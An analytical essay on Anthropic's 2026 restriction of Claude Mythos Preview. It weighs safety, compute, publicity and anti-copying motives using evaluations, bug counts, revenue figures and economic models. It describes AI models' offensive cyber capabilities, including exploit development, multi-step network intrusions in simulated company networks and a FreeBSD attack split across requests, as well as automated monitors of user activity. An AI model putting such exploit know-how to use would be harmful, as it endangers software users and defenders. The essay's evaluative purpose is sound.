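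For the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, they estimate that a 24-week head start would lower attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. The estimate is rough because the figures for what each AI model can do came from a language model playing five kinds of security expert. But in the simulation, a head start of a given length has the same effect whatever the developer's reasons for granting it.

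Withholding a system also gives less protection over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, explains that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More people then find it worthwhile to acquire the capability. Withholding a system for a year may therefore prevent a good deal of harm in the first few months but very little by the end.

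The delay of the first Claude shows that an act can work better as evidence of a company's intentions than as protection against harm. The delay probably cost Anthropic a lot and gave outsiders some reason to trust the company. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after Amodei decided to hold Claude back, and the race he feared began. At most, the delay may have postponed the race slightly.

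Evidential value still matters to anyone who has to predict what a developer will do when the rewards change. If *B* fell from 110 to 50, seven of the ten imaginary developers would release their systems, and no one could have predicted which seven from their past restraint. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Perrigo that voluntary safety commitments could "easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and that governments should build regulation around them.

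In the example, a legal penalty of 60 for releasing a dangerous system would make the indifferent developers withhold theirs when *B* is 50. The government would need to know which systems were dangerous, though not which developers were careful, and much of the information about the systems comes from the developers.

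## Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over why it was withheld

Anthropic's refusal to put Mythos Preview on general release in April 2026 made news around the world, unlike its delay of the first Claude in 2022, which drew little immediate attention. Anthropic said that the model was too good at breaking into software. Critics soon suspected other reasons: that the company lacked the computers to serve more customers, wanted publicity, or wanted to stop rivals from copying the model. Each explanation implies something different about who would get access, on what terms and for how long, so Anthropic's conduct over the following months can help to test them.

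### From the leak to general release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, after the company had spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. Anthropic had not taken this precaution with any earlier model.

The public learned about Mythos in March, when Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post by misconfiguring the software that manages its website, and Fortune reported the model's existence. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft, in which Anthropic called the model "a step change" and warned that a coming wave of such models would exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

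The official announcement followed on 7 April. Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped eventually to offer "Mythos-class" models widely. It would first need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it intended to test on a less capable model.

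On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then, the first 50 or so members had found over 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. On 9 June, Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available and gave its vetted partners Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. In October, it merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals can apply.

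### Two skills an attacker needs

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes between two skills that an attacker needs and that Anthropic had mentioned together. Discovery means finding a weakness, such as a line of code that lets a program write past the end of the memory reserved for it. Exploit development means working out what to send the program so that the weakness crashes it or runs the attacker's commands.

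Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting its release, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The company was most concerned that the model could turn weaknesses into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete attack.

Defenders rely more on finding weaknesses than on exploiting them, since they can usually repair a weakness without building an attack. But a working exploit proves that a reported weakness is real, which saves software maintainers from chasing false alarms. The skill at building exploits that made Mythos dangerous therefore also made it better at defence, although a model with much less of that skill would still have been useful to defenders.

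### Tests of its attacks

Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could exploit flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

The test left out several of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox, which limits the damage a malicious web page can do. Anthropic also found that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When it removed those two, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. The test therefore shows a large improvement at one difficult step of an attack, but it does not show that the model could take over a Firefox user's computer.

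The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell, tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises that involve breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to do so. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16.

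In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table shows how many of ten attempts each model finished, both on "The Last Ones" and on "Cooling Tower", a second simulation based on industrial equipment:

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
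| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 3 |

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers also gave it access to the networks and told it to attack them. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

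Claude Mythos Preview had two versions, which confused the public argument. Epoch AI explains that Glasswing's members had the stronger version, while some of the early comparisons used the weaker one, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had been released without causing a catastrophe. They were right about the weaker version, but outsiders couldn't run the stronger one to see how it differed.

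Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On that index, the members' version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The size of the lead is uncertain, but the results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance in writing exploits.

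### Firefox, curl and the search for flaws

Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws was harder to check, because the company could not describe most of them without helping attackers. It instead published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the hidden details. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that the company had those details in April. Until then, a hash gives no evidence that the flaw is real or serious.

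Outsiders could check the few flaws that developers had already fixed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the software developer Willison (2026) looked up one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He found that the project had released a fix on 25 March and that the surrounding code was 27 years old, as Anthropic had said. Willison thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz", but he expected the caution was justified this time.

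He also relied on maintainers of widely used software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. This account supports the general alarm more than the claim that Mythos was special, because most people sending such reports must have been using models already on sale.

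The most detailed account from a user comes from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that its work with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in one version of the browser, and its work with Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in another. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that its engineers rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. They published a sample of the bug reports, including ones on a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old bug.

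The rise from 22 to 271 reflects more than the change of model. Between the two efforts, Mozilla built software that assigned the model a file, had it write a test to reproduce each suspected bug, and discarded any bug the test did not reproduce. Mozilla then ran many copies in parallel. This system was already finding serious bugs with Opus 4.6 when Mythos Preview arrived. Mozilla credits both better models and its own improved methods, but did not report running the two models on the same code with the same budget.

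Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Apart from the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 itself, roughly a third of those by running other AI models in the same system. A high rating also doesn't mean an attacker could use the bug. Mozilla bases its ratings on how the program crashes, generally without building an exploit, and most attackers would have to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of defence.

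According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mythos's advantage was speed, since no human team could have found 271 so quickly. Speed would also help an attacker the most, because an attacker needs only a few useful flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

Other organisations reported a similar surge. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits for this work. An older model might also have found many of the flaws with that much more searching.

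Results from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on a vast number of devices, suggest the same. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and reported four others that turned out to be false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that it found more than the AI tools he had already used. He called the April launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026). His *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) notes that many people have since replied that curl is among the most carefully checked programs in existence. If so, curl had few flaws left to find, and the result is little evidence of how Mythos would do on ordinary software that nobody has checked with AI.

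### Could cheaper models have done it?

Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, which has run its own AI system for finding flaws since 2025 and so has a commercial interest in the dispute. He gave small, cheap models code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that all eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker take complete control of a machine over a network. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model worked out the full chain of errors behind it.

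Fort had given the models the faulty function and explained its role, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it in an entire operating system. A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Fort tested six models three times each on the repaired code. Only one correctly called it safe every time, and three were wrong every time.

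False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags 10% of the sound functions will produce 999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its reports will be real. Fort responds that the surrounding system must filter out the errors, and that this system matters more than the model. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

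The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second attempt, in which the firm Vidoc Security gave an open-source tool for working through code to two commercially available models. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. This is a fairer test than Fort's, but Vidoc also knew in advance that there was a flaw to find.

The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that sceptics widely cited Fort's experiment without mentioning how much help the models received. Fort replied in the comments that readers should judge AISLE by its record of finding previously unknown flaws in heavily checked programs, which he considers as good as that of Mythos or better. That record shows that others could already find serious flaws with AI, but not what Mythos Preview would have found in the same programs with the same money,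 a comparison Fort could not run while access was limited.

None of the small models matched the most inventive part of the FreeBSD attack. Mythos Preview had room for about 304 bytes but needed more than 1,000, so it split the attack across 15 requests. Several of Fort's models suggested other ways around the limit, which nobody tested. The attempts to reproduce Anthropic's results therefore weaken its claim about finding vulnerabilities much more than its claim about exploiting them.

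### The users Anthropic did not choose

While Fort had to use substitutes, a few people had gained access to Mythos Preview without permission. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed on 21 April that members of a private online forum had got into the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity.

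Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was online, using details about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no sign that its core systems were affected.

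David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of letting an outsider in, the probability of at least one leak is

$$P(\text{leak}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in a thousand, the risk is 5% with 50 people and about 86% with 2,000. Adding 150 organisations in June would have raised it further. Lindner's other conclusion, that China must already have the model, goes too far, but a government would have had more skill and more reason to get in than a group of curious forum members.

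The breach gives outsiders reason to think the restriction offered less protection, because people Anthropic had not vetted also had access. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motive. A company that sincerely feared the model could still have managed its contractors badly, and one that wanted publicity would hardly have wanted this kind. But the breach came soon after the March leak, and two lapses in a month are hard to reconcile with the care that such a danger would require.

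### Danger or a shortage of computers?

Anthropic chose users by the harm that an attack on them could do, limited what they did with the model, and monitored its use, as it should have if danger was the reason for withholding it. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work, and new members had to meet security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of those who joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Some of these choices would also suit a company looking for important customers, but Anthropic gave access to maintainers of free software, who have little money to spend on AI.

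Anthropic used automated monitors to look for three kinds of activity by users of Claude Mythos Preview: plainly prohibited work such as building computer worms, risky work such as exploit development, and common work such as looking for flaws. It did not block its chosen partners from any of these, but it wrote in April that in a general release it would block the first kind and, in most cases, the second.

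The 9 June release was early if the aim was to let defenders finish first. Defenders were still struggling with the flaws they had found, and Anthropic wrote on 2 June that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. The release makes more sense if Anthropic had decided to rely on Fable 5's safeguards and no longer needed defenders to be ready.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. According to The Decoder's summary, the Financial Times cited several people with knowledge of the matter who said the company was holding the model back until it had enough. Amodei has denied that this was the reason but has acknowledged that demand outgrew the company's plans.

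*Release tension*, a news article on the restriction, presents circumstantial evidence that limited computing capacity was a reason for it. Anthropic had recently limited how much customers could use Claude at busy times. It charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, which suggests the model needed far more computing power. By restricting access, the company could admit customers only as capacity allowed.

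Anthropic could have had enough computing capacity for Glasswing's free credits but not for a general release, even though a company short of computers would not normally give their use away. The credits were small by the standards of general demand. At the lower of Mythos Preview's two prices, which applies to text the model reads, $100 million buys 4 trillion tokens. Platformer reports that Meta's employees alone had recently used 60 trillion tokens of AI in about a month.

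A shortage does not explain the terms, however. A seller short of computing power has no need to forbid customers from using the model for accounting. A shortage explains even less after June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Anthropic set the same prices for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two models differed in their safeguards. If they need similar computing power, as their prices suggest, a shortage cannot be why Anthropic sold one to everyone and kept the other for vetted partners.

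The AI policy writer Dean Ball said that safety and limited capacity could both be reasons the model was withheld, and the evidence fits that view best. Concern about attacks explains the choice of users and the limits on use. A capacity shortage may explain some of the delay, and would have made that concern easier to act on.

### Publicity and protection from copying

Anthropic did much of what a company would do if it wanted only publicity: make alarming claims that outsiders could not check, name impressive partners and begin selling while people still remembered the story. Sam Altman called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and even Lindner, who took the threat seriously, was unsure how much of the danger was real. Fable 5 appeared nine weeks after the announcement and just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public.

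But Anthropic also gave the model to people who could have embarrassed it. The AI Security Institute was free to report a poor result, and Stenberg published one. If the restriction were a publicity stunt, Anthropic would not need to monitor users, and would gain nothing from keeping Mythos 5 restricted once a similar model was on general sale. The leaked draft shows that Anthropic planned to warn about cyberattacks before it saw how the public would react, but a company planning a publicity campaign would have written the same thing.

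Publicity therefore explains how Anthropic announced the restriction better than it explains why the company imposed it. Publicity may also have influenced Anthropic's claims. The company described a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, but the evidence for a leap in finding them is much weaker. Mozilla now advises everyone to start with the models already available, but a reader of the announcement could easily have concluded that only Mythos could find such flaws, and might have waited for access.

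TechCrunch's *Is Anthropic limiting the release of Mythos to protect the internet* asked whether security was a cover for a bigger problem at Anthropic. That problem could be distillation, a way of copying a model that requires access to it. If Anthropic mainly feared distillation, it should have kept competitors out above all, and cybersecurity safeguards would not have made it comfortable with a general release.

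Copying was probably not Anthropic's main fear. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop their own models, were among the first partners, although their contracts limited them to security work. Fable 5 then let any paying customer collect answers on most subjects. According to Nolan, early data showed that at least 95% of Fable sessions never fell back on a weaker model.

The restriction may still have slowed copying by competitors outside the programme. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so adding nine weeks to its lead would have been useful. Given the choice of partners, this was probably a welcome side effect rather than the main purpose.

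### Was the June release a reversal?

Gary Marcus, who had accused Anthropic of a strategy of "scare, hype, release", saw the June launch of Fable 5 as a reversal, because it put on public sale a model of a class that had been withheld in April as too dangerous.

The release of Fable 5 followed the plan Anthropic had announced in April, which was to release models like Mythos Preview widely once it had better safeguards. Fable 5 came with blocks on the abilities that had caused the alarm. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general release, and it gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

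The timing is harder to defend. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which it had "yet to develop", and that to its knowledge no other developer had developed them either. Seven days later it released Fable 5, citing greater confidence in its guardrails. Anthropic may have finished testing the guardrails that week, its statement may already have been out of date when published, or it may have settled for safeguards weaker than those it had described. Anthropic's product head, Dianne Na Penn, told Nolan that the company expected to block some harmless requests at first and would improve the safeguards after launch, because it wanted to make the model available "as soon as we could".

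Outsiders could test these safeguards, because anyone could buy Fable 5 and try to get around them. But Anthropic, which was preparing to sell its shares, itself judged that the safeguards were good enough to end the restriction.

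## What restricting Mythos earned and cost Anthropic

Anthropic's business grew quickly after it withheld Mythos Preview. Its valuation more than doubled between February and May 2026, banks and governments became interested in the model, and some of the world's largest companies joined the restricted-access programme. Some of this would have happened without the restriction. Anthropic also gave away computing time, turned down customers who would have paid, and kept its best model off the market while rivals worked on theirs.

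### Banks, governments and partners

Marcus recalls a panic that began partly with an Axios tweet, reached Thomas Friedman at the New York Times and came with "hushed meetings in Washington". The German banks and the Bank of England reacted to Mythos within days. They would have worried about such a model even if it had been on sale, but they could then have bought access and tested it on their own systems without Anthropic's permission.

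Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos in April and about 150 more in June. These numbers show how much access the company was willing to give, but not how many organisations asked for it. Anthropic could have admitted the same 150 from a waiting list of 160 or 16,000.

Organisations that used Mythos also spread its name. Mozilla put it in the title of its report on repairing Firefox, and Daniel Stenberg of curl put it in the title of his own write-up, although he was unimpressed. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and could use their membership of Glasswing to promote them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a stake in the model's sales because Anthropic offered it to members through the three companies' cloud services as well as its own API. Praise from these partners is therefore weaker evidence about Mythos than Mozilla's published bug reports,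 which outsiders can check.

The programme's status made the unauthorised access in April more embarrassing for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) noted that the company considered the model powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks.

### Revenue and valuation around April 2026

Marcus points out that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the company called Mythos too dangerous to release. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, collected the valuations from the company's funding rounds, along with its annualised run rate, which is the recent pace of sales scaled up to a full year. Fortune (2026) supplies the April figure, published three days after the Mythos announcement:

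| Date | Run rate | Valuation | Valuation divided by run rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2025 | Over $5 billion | $183 billion | Under 37 |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | $380 billion | 27 |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | – | – |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion | $965 billion | Under 21 |

Between February and May, Anthropic's valuation rose 2.5-fold while its run rate rose at least 3.4-fold, so investors paid less for each dollar of sales after the announcement than before it. If the mystique of Mythos had raised the valuation regardless of sales, the ratio of valuation to sales should have risen. But that ratio tends to fall as a company grows and has less growth ahead of it, so there could still have been a modest premium. Peterson also warns that investors may have agreed on a price well before a company announced it.

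The restriction could instead have raised the valuation by raising sales, but sales were already growing very fast. If the run rate took about two months to go from $14 billion to $30 billion, it grew by about 46% a month. At that pace, it would have reached $43 billion four weeks after the announcement, $46 billion after five weeks and $51 billion after six. Anthropic dated its figure of over $47 billion only to "earlier in May", so the figure is consistent with that growth rate.

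Mythos Preview itself could have contributed only a little to the increase. For it to account for even a tenth of the extra $17 billion, the 50 or so organisations with access would have had to spend an average of $34 million a year each on it. Any large effect must have come from customers who heard about Mythos and bought other Claude models.

Most of the growth has simpler explanations. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, had reached a run rate of $2.5 billion by February. One web-traffic firm estimated that visits to Anthropic's chatbot site rose from 288 million in February to 722 million in March. A leak revealed Mythos in March too, but Anthropic did not officially announce it until April.

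A before-and-after comparison of quarterly revenue can be misleading. Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

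Revenue grew by almost 150% in a quarter when Anthropic kept its best model off general sale for all but the last three weeks, and by 45% in the following quarter. The slowdown came after the model went on general sale, but Mowshowitz suggests other reasons for it: customers disliked some of Anthropic's other models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, Fable had problems over data retention, and demand may dip in summer.

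No one knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without the restriction. Growth might have slowed in April without the publicity, since no company can grow by 46% a month for long. It might also have been faster if customers had been able to buy Mythos.

A share price would have helped a little, because an analyst could have compared it just before and after the announcement. Prediction markets now provide something similar, and Mowshowitz reports that they marked Anthropic down by about 4% on its third-quarter results. But even a sharp rise on 7 April would have been ambiguous, because investors learned that day both that Anthropic had built a very capable model and that it would not sell the model to most customers. They could have bid up the price because of the model's capability even if they disliked the restriction.

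### The price of access

Anthropic charged Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. It later charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5. For a job in which the model reads 2 million tokens of code and writes 0.4 million tokens in reply, the prices work out as follows:

| Model | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos Preview | $50 | $50 | $100 |
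| Fable 5 | $20 | $20 | $40 |

Both prices for Mythos Preview are 2.5 times those for Fable 5, so the ratio is the same for any job. The extra $60 may not all be a premium for exclusivity, because the two models differ in more than who can buy them. Mythos Preview may have needed more computing power, and Anthropic had two more months to learn to run such models cheaply before it priced Fable 5. A company short of computers might also set a high price to discourage waste.

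Mythos 5 allows a better comparison, since Anthropic sold it only to vetted partners but at the same list price as Fable 5, which was on general sale. Anthropic may have benefited from exclusivity in other ways, such as customer loyalty, but it did not charge more per token for it.

Many members also paid less than the list price for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits. That would cover a million jobs of the size in the table. If members used *X* dollars' worth of the model at list prices and spent all the credits, their average payment for each $100 job was

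$$100\left(1-\frac{100\text{ million}}{X}\right)$$

This equals Fable's $40 when *X* is about $167 million. If members used less than that, they paid less per token on average for the restricted model than the public later paid for Fable 5.

The credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since the list price presumably exceeded the cost of running the model. At Fable's prices, the same number of tokens would have been worth $40 million. But if Anthropic's computers were fully occupied, serving members for free also meant serving fewer paying customers. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

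### Could the restriction have weakened rivals?

A developer that earns little from selling a restricted model might still profit by denying it to competitors. Economists call it foreclosure when a company uses its control of an input to weaken rivals that depend on it. Besanson's April 2026 paper models a company that sells both access to its AI and its own products built on that AI. Anthropic fits this description because Claude Code competes with programming tools such as Cursor and Replit, whose makers buy access to Claude.

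Besanson measures the incentive with two quantities. The tier gap is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best one on general sale, as a share of the restricted model's capability:

$$\tau = \frac{\overline{Q}-\underline{Q}}{\overline{Q}}$$

Besanson compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.7 and puts the tier gap, τ, between 0.25 and 0.40 for cybersecurity. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the fraction of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model. In Proposition 5, Besanson states that the developer's gain from foreclosure rises with the tier gap if some customers are excluded, and rises with exclusivity if there is a tier gap.

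The proof assumes that the developer's own product and its partners' products use the better model. Customers then move towards those products and away from the excluded ones. Suppose that the developer and three rivals sell equally good products at the same price, and that customers find buying nothing just as attractive. If the better model raises a product's appeal by half a unit on Besanson's scale, the market divides like this:

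| Who has the better model | Developer's share | Share of each excluded rival |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 21.7% | – |
| Developer and one rival | 26.2% | 15.9% |
| Developer only | 29.2% | 17.7% |

This counts the customers the developer wins but not the fees it loses. By excluding all three rivals, the developer gains another 7.5% of the market. With the better model, the rivals would have served 65% of the market and paid the developer an extra fee per customer. Leaving aside what they pay for the ordinary model, exclusion is profitable only if that extra fee is less than about 11% of the developer's profit on each of its own customers.

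The proof of Proposition 5 does not subtract these lost fees when exclusivity rises, though the paper's main model of service quality does. That model implies that Anthropic has almost no reason to favour its own chatbot over its API customers, because about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses and the API.

A more important difference between Glasswing and the proof is that Anthropic did not give its own customers the better model. It confined Mythos Preview to security work, so Claude Code users had no more access to it than Cursor users did. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos since February and may have built better products with it, but that advantage is less direct than the one Besanson describes.

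Besanson's figure for exclusivity is also inconsistent with the paper's own definition. The paper sets κ at 0.95 on the grounds that only about 12 partners had access. Anthropic's list has 12 names, but one of them is Anthropic. The company had also admitted more than 40 other organisations, for a total of roughly 50, and Besanson reports that it had more than 300,000 business customers. If all the members were paying customers,

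$$\kappa = 1-\frac{50}{300{,}000}\approx 0.9998$$

A value of 0.95 would mean that 15,000 customers had access. That might be reasonable if Besanson had weighted customers by their spending, since the members include some very large companies, but the definition doesn't weight them. Correcting the value barely changes the paper's conclusion. The product of τ and κ rises from 0.24–0.38 to 0.25–0.40, and both ranges are above 0.2, the level at which Besanson would have regulators look more closely.

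The larger problem is that the measure hardly changes with who gets access. When Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 organisations in June, κ fell only to 0.9993. Whether CrowdStrike has the model matters a great deal to a competing security company without it, but barely affects a measure based on 300,000 customers.

Besanson allows an exception for safety. If open release would cause expected harm *E*, and restriction prevents a fraction *G* of it, then restriction benefits society when *GE* exceeds the losses to customers and from reduced competition. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its reason for the restriction and its conditions for a wider release, and admit everyone with a comparable need. Besanson judged that Glasswing met these requirements in April, partly because its members included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic.

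These conditions test a developer's conduct more than *G*. A developer could meet all of them with a restriction that prevented very little harm, for example because attackers already had something similar. Besanson doesn't claim to know the net effect of restricting the cyber model. The paper's illustrative figure is zero, with a range of $5 billion a year in either direction.

Besanson also argues that the profits from a restricted model last as long as its developer withholds it. But Besanson assumes there is only one AI supplier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already about as good at hacking as the early version of Mythos Preview.

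### Impressions that outlast use

Few people who read about Mythos could try it, so most had to judge it from descriptions. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a description matters when people can use the model. Each of 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models. A web page introduced the model with a name and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a better model than the one they used for another third, and described a worse one for the rest.

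Before using a model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for those who had read a deflated one, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. Their ratings of its intelligence were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would rate the model as more intelligent than a random person from the second about 68% of the time.

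Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write to a prospective employer and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, the two groups' ratings were closer but still differed. The quality of their work depended on which model they had, and the description had no detectable effect. The quality of the work also didn't predict how much people changed their minds. They thought better of the model if it had met their expectations or they had become more confident working with it.

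Most of the initial 0.66-point gap in perceived intelligence came from the deflated descriptions. People who read an accurate description gave an average rating of 5.33, only 0.13 points below those who read an inflated one. A company that exaggerates may therefore gain much less than 0.66 points. And the more a description overstated the model, the further ratings fell after use.

Morabito and colleagues varied names and capability scores but did not tell anyone that a model was dangerous or had been withheld by its developer, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about Mythos. It also lasted a single session, with paid online participants. The results do suggest that a reputation can last after people have used the product a little, and most people can't use a withheld model at all. But Anthropic could profit from most of its new admirers only if they bought a different Claude model,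 and the experiment did not test whether a description of one model affects opinions of another.

### Amodei's answer to Nathan Calvin

In October 2026, Amodei listed what he thought Anthropic had lost for the sake of safety. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies and had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft of an AI bill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange. Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic was and gave nine reasons for doubt, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, a revised Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped unilateral commitments to slow down, and the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law.

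Amodei answered by listing nine decisions that he said had been good for safety and expensive for the company. They included withholding Mythos, supporting California's AI safety law, blocking risky biology requests, and refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He called some of Calvin's examples ordinary business, defended others, and admitted that a few were mistakes. He also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, an argument that would justify much of the spending Calvin objected to.

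Amodei put the Mythos delay at about four months, a figure that *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, 15 weeks before the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. Six of those weeks came before the April announcement, and Anthropic would have needed some of them to test and prepare any new model. The restriction therefore probably caused a delay closer to the remaining nine weeks.

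Amodei gave no estimate of the lost revenue, as 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) points out, but a rough one is possible. If the $11.6 billion of second-quarter revenue came in evenly, Anthropic earned about $8 billion in nine weeks. If a general release would have raised sales by 10%, the delay cost $800 million, eight times the list value of the usage credits. But the loss could have been close to zero if the company had no spare computing capacity, because a release would mostly have moved customers from one Claude model to another.

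Amodei's list also leaves out whatever Anthropic gained from these decisions, such as the publicity for Mythos. An outsider would have to weigh those gains against the losses. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every item.

Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions required substantial sacrifices and does not think any of them was a scheme. He adds that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to decide as it did, sometimes in ways the public could not see. A company deserves less credit for a sacrifice it had no real choice about, but Mowshowitz does not say whether Mythos was one of these cases.

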